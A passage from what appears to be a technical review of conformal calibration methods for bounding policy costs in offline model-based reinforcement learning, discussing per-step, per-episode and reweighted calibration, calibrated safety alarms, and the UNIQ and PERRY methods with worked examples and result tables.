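Researchers have long used the plentiful data from individual steps to correct dynamics models. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a model's predicted probabilities should match the observed frequencies. With a recalibrated model, their system matched or beat the best results on HalfCheetah with half as many samples as the leading method of the time. Singh's separate multipliers for each rollout length are another such correction. These corrections can improve planning, but they don't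 bound a policy's total cost. A bound on each step's cost that holds 95 percent of the time fails on average at five steps in a 100-step episode, and nothing limits how far the cost exceeds the bound at those steps.

Steps from the same trajectory are also not exchangeable with steps from a new one, because each step depends on those before it. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, therefore reduce each held-out trajectory to its largest one-step error and calibrate on those maxima. With the stated probability, the resulting limit holds at every step of a new trajectory. The sample size is the number of trajectories, so 50,000 steps from 50 trajectories count as 50 cases. In a simulated driving task, Seo and Bajcsy used 1,000 held-out trajectories and an error rate of 1 percent.

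#### Whole episodes

Calibrating on whole episodes gives a bound on the cost of one future episode, whereas the budget applies to the expected cost. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, distinguish between a prediction interval, which should contain a single outcome, and a confidence interval, which should contain an average. Neither can stand in for the other:

- In the earlier example, half of a policy's episodes cost 0 and half cost 40, which meets a budget of 25. A 95 percent bound on a single episode is 40, so using that bound would reject the policy.
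- If 96 percent of the episodes cost 0 and 4 percent cost 1,000, the expected cost is 40. A 95 percent bound on a single episode can be 0, so using it would approve a policy that is far over budget.

The second error is the dangerous one, and it arises when accidents are rare but have a high cost. Knowing the maximum possible cost limits this error. If at least 95 percent of a policy's episodes cost no more than 18, and none can cost more than 100, the expected cost is at most 0.95 × 18 + 0.05 × 100 = 22.1. This calculation requires the 95 percent figure to hold for this particular policy and bound, but conformal calibration guarantees it only on average.

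#### Whole policies

Calibrating a bound on J_c itself requires a set of policies, each with an ensemble prediction and a known true cost. Such data are rare offline, because the recordings often come from a single behaviour policy, which supplies at most one known cost, and measuring another policy's cost means running it. The policies with known costs are also usually ones that somebody considered safe enough to run, whereas the new policy was found by searching for high reward and low predicted cost.

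A simulator can supply many policies with known costs, but the engineer must then assume that the ensemble's errors in simulation are exchangeable with its errors in the real warehouse. Estimating each true cost from a few episodes creates a smaller problem, because the ratios then include measurement noise and the guarantee applies to a similarly noisy measurement of the new policy's cost rather than to J_c.

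### When the new policy acts differently

Another weakness of calibrating on recorded steps or episodes is that it measures errors only where the recorded policy goes. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much coverage is lost when the actions change but the model stays the same.

Mittal and Gupta used a published model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will show next, and 192 recorded steps in which the arm picked up, pushed or folded things. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and actual images, after a neural network had converted each into a list of numbers. The model's errors tended to be larger for larger movements (rank correlation 0.82), so they drew the calibration steps mostly from the small movements and the test steps mostly from the large ones. Each run used 500 calibration steps and 10,000 test steps, all drawn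 with replacement, and they did 50 runs for each strength of this shift.

The remedy is to give more weight to calibration steps that the new policy would produce more often:

1. For each calibration step, compute the density ratio, which is how many times as likely its state and action are under the new policy as under the recorded one. This is the step's weight.
2. Compute the weight of the new step in the same way, and assign this step an infinite error, because its real error is unknown.
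3. Sort all the errors and add up the weights from the lowest error upwards until they reach 1 − a of the total. The error at that point is the limit.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal procedure. The table shows results for a 90 percent target. The first column is the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted steps that would be about as informative as the weighted ones.

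| Shift | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, reweighted | Effective sample size | Coverage, weights capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 | 90.3% |
| 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 | 90.6% |
| 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 | 90.8% |
| 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 | 83.8% |

Under the strongest shift, ordinary calibration achieved only 55.0 percent coverage. Reweighting the 500 calibration steps restored coverage to about 91 percent, but reduced the effective sample size to 73 because a few steps had most of the total weight. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size to 125 and lowered coverage to 83.8 percent. The larger effective sample size is misleading because the capped weights calibrate for a different policy from the one that will be run.

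Mittal and Gupta estimated the weights in the table by training a classifier to tell calibration steps from test steps, using only information available before the outcome. If the two groups are equally large and the classifier gives a step probability h of coming from the test distribution, the step's weight is h/(1 − h). The loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the intended distribution and the one that the estimated weights imply. That distance was below 1 percent here, partly because the classifier had exactly the right form for the artificial shift, which the engineer doesn't know for real changes of policy.

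The guarantee also requires that the environment respond to a given state and action as it did in the recordings, and that the recordings include every kind of step the new policy takes. The ramp doesn't meet the second condition because the recorded policy never used it. The density ratio there is infinite, and no weighting of the recordings can produce a collision that they don't contain.

If the recorded policy used the ramp occasionally, the procedure's limit would at least reflect the shortage of data. Suppose there are 19 calibration steps with a weight of 1 each, and the new step has a weight of 20. The new step's error, which the procedure treats as infinite, holds 20/39 of the total weight, so the procedure gives no finite 95 percent limit. An ensemble's spread can stay small in the same situation.

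#### Weights for a whole episode

Mittal and Gupta's guarantee covers the prediction error of one step and involves neither an ensemble nor a policy's cost. It is hard to extend to whole episodes because the weights multiply across steps. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the recorded one to take each of 100 actions, the episode's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

One can also select records instead of weighting them, but the selection must correct for how often the recorded policy took each route. Suppose the recorded policy took route A 80 percent of the time and route B 20 percent, and the new policy will take each half the time. Drawing a route from the new policy for each record, and keeping the record if the two match, keeps half of each group. The selection therefore still contains 80 percent route A instead of 50.

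Zhang and colleagues instead draw from an auxiliary policy, proportional to the new policy's probabilities divided by the recorded ones. In this example, the auxiliary policy picks A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent. The engineer keeps a record only if the draw matches the recorded route, which leaves 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent of the records as route A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent as route B, the intended mix. If the recorded policy's probabilities are known, their intervals have the stated coverage with any amount of data. But matching on a single decision discards 68 percent of the records. If ten such decisions all had to match, about one record in 89,000 would remain.

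### Calibrating an alarm

Some systems use conformal calibration to set the level of disagreement that triggers an alarm. The resulting guarantee is about how often the alarm sounds, and it can hold without limiting any error.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* sets its filter's disagreement threshold using held-out familiar trajectories. It takes a high quantile of the disagreement within each trajectory, then uses a high quantile of those values across trajectories as the threshold. As a result, with a stated probability, a new familiar trajectory will exceed the threshold on at most a small, chosen share of its steps.

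This limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the alarm sounds when it should, since an alarm that never sounds has no false alarms either. The calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations, so they can't show how many the alarm would miss. According to the paper, the guarantee covers only familiar data, and predictions can be wrong even there.

The alarm helped in practice. In a simulated driving task in which the recordings contained no failures, the filter with the calibrated threshold recognised 95 percent of the unsafe states, but only 43 percent when the threshold was raised by 0.3. In a block-pulling task, the failure rate was 20 percent with the filter and 30 percent with one that lacked the disagreement alarm. Researchers could measure these benefits because their simulator included real failures, but the calibration would have offered the same guarantee even if the alarm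 had missed all of them.

To limit missed failures, one has to calibrate on failures. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) did this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. A learned model predicts the probability of a spill, and the robot stops if that probability is above a threshold. Kim and colleagues recorded 50 spills and set the threshold so that about 12 percent of spills would be missed.

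They compared a model that used only camera images with one that also used a touch sensor, which helps to tell whether the bottle is full. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, both let 14 percent of spills through, close to the target. With an empty bottle, the robot completed 60 percent of its harmless pouring motions with the touch sensor and 18 percent with only the camera. As with a poor spread, the weaker predictor kept its coverage but blocked more harmless motions. Obtaining the guarantee required 50 real spills.

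### What UNIQ calibrates

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, applies conformal calibration directly to an ensemble for offline reinforcement learning. The method sets aside a fifth of the recorded steps. On each one, it computes the Bellman residual, the amount by which the ensemble's mean prediction V is inconsistent from one step to the next. For costs, this would be

| c + γ·V(next state) − V(current state) |

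It takes a high quantile q of these residuals and divides the spread in every state by q. Where the result is above 1, it treats this as a sign of poor data and makes training more cautious.

The conformal theorem guarantees, with the stated probability, that the residual of a new step from the same recordings is at most q, but it doesn't bound the error of the predicted cost. Suppose every step costs 0.2 and γ is 0.99, so the true future cost is 20 everywhere. If the mean prediction is 10 everywhere, each residual is |0.2 + 9.9 − 10| = 0.1, but the cost error is 10. A small inconsistency that repeats at every step can produce a cost error 1/(1 − γ) times as large, here 100 times.

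UNIQ's first proposition doesn't calibrate the spread either. It states that, in familiar states, the spread exceeds q with at most the permitted probability. The argument is that spread and residuals both tend to be small in familiar states and large in unfamiliar ones, but this doesn't imply the limit. For example, suppose the correct value is 20 in every state and two members always predict 10 and 30. Their mean is always correct, so the residuals and q are all zero. The spread is 10, so it exceeds q in every state. Upadhyay accurately describes q elsewhere in the paper as a scale factor "rather than a per-state conformal guarantee".

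The quantity q may well be useful as a scale factor. UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine standard tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on. In a test on one Hopper dataset, removing the division by q lowered the score from 59.3 to 16.1. The size of this effect is uncertain because the test used a single random seed and the full method scored 101.6 on the same dataset in the main results.

UNIQ also subtracts a multiple, k, of the unscaled spread from its value estimates, and the calibration did not remove the need to choose k for each task. Setting k to 1 worked well on one dataset for a two-legged walker but gave a score of only 13.7 on the Hopper dataset, where the chosen setting was 0.

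### Correcting the model with real episodes

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses real outcomes to correct a model's prediction rather than to rescale its spread. Its two methods work with rewards and combine recorded episodes with ones generated by a learned model.

One of them, CP-Gen, makes an interval for a policy's value from a given starting state. It pairs each recorded episode with generated ones from the same start, computes the differences in total reward, and reweights them for the new policy. It then adds the conformal band around these differences to the model's average prediction. By the theorem, the band contains the difference between a single real episode and a single generated one with nearly the stated probability. Mandyam and colleagues use the shifted band as an interval for the expected value, which doesn't follow in general, for the same reason that a bound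 on one episode's cost isn't a bound on J_c.

The other method, DR-PPI, estimates the expected value over all starting states, which is the counterpart of J_c. Written for costs, the estimate is

average generated cost + average of (w × recorded cost − generated cost from the same start)

All the generated episodes follow the new policy, and w is the recorded episode's weight. The second term measures the model's error on real data. If the model predicts costs that are 10 too low on average, this term adds about 10, even if every ensemble member makes the same low prediction. The method fits the model on one half of the recordings and computes the correction from the other, so that the error is measured on data not used for fitting. It then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

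Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts a cost of 20, and 100 held-out episodes give corrections that average 6 with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the correction is 20/√100 = 2. Ignoring the small error from simulating a finite number of episodes, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is 20 + 6 + 1.64 × 2 = 29.3. This calculation doesn't use ensemble spread. A better model still tightens the bound, because its predictions follow the real episodes more closely and the corrections vary less.

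Mandyam and colleagues proved that DR-PPI's intervals reach their stated coverage as the amount of data grows. They tested both methods in four settings with a target coverage of 95 percent.

| Setting | Coverage, CP-Gen | Coverage, DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | 98% | 96% |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 92% | 96% |
| HalfCheetah | 92% | 96% |
| Hospital records | 94% | 98% |

Each figure comes from 50 repetitions, or 25 for HalfCheetah, so differences of three or four percentage points could be due to chance. But these experiments repeat the estimate many times and compare it with a policy's true value, which the studies of ensemble spread do not do.

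When Mandyam and colleagues pooled generated and recorded episodes without the correction, the intervals missed the true value in all four settings. In inventory control, such an interval was about 50 wide, compared with about 1,900 for DR-PPI. Generating more episodes takes almost no effort, so an engineer can make the interval as narrow as desired, but it narrows around an estimate that includes the model's error.

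The corrected intervals were often little better than those from recorded episodes alone. On HalfCheetah, DR-PPI's interval was 282 wide, while reweighting the recorded episodes without any model gave a width of 272. In the sepsis simulation, where chance plays a larger role and the model was good, DR-PPI reduced the width from 1.48 to 1.19.

The method requires the recorded policy's probability of taking each action. In inventory control, the recorded policy chose among 11 actions with equal probability, about 0.09 each. DR-PPI's coverage fell from 96 to 90 percent when the assumed probabilities were off by 0.01, and to 82 percent when they were off by 0.02. Both methods also rely on the recorded policy sometimes taking every action that the new one would, so they can't correct for the ramp either.
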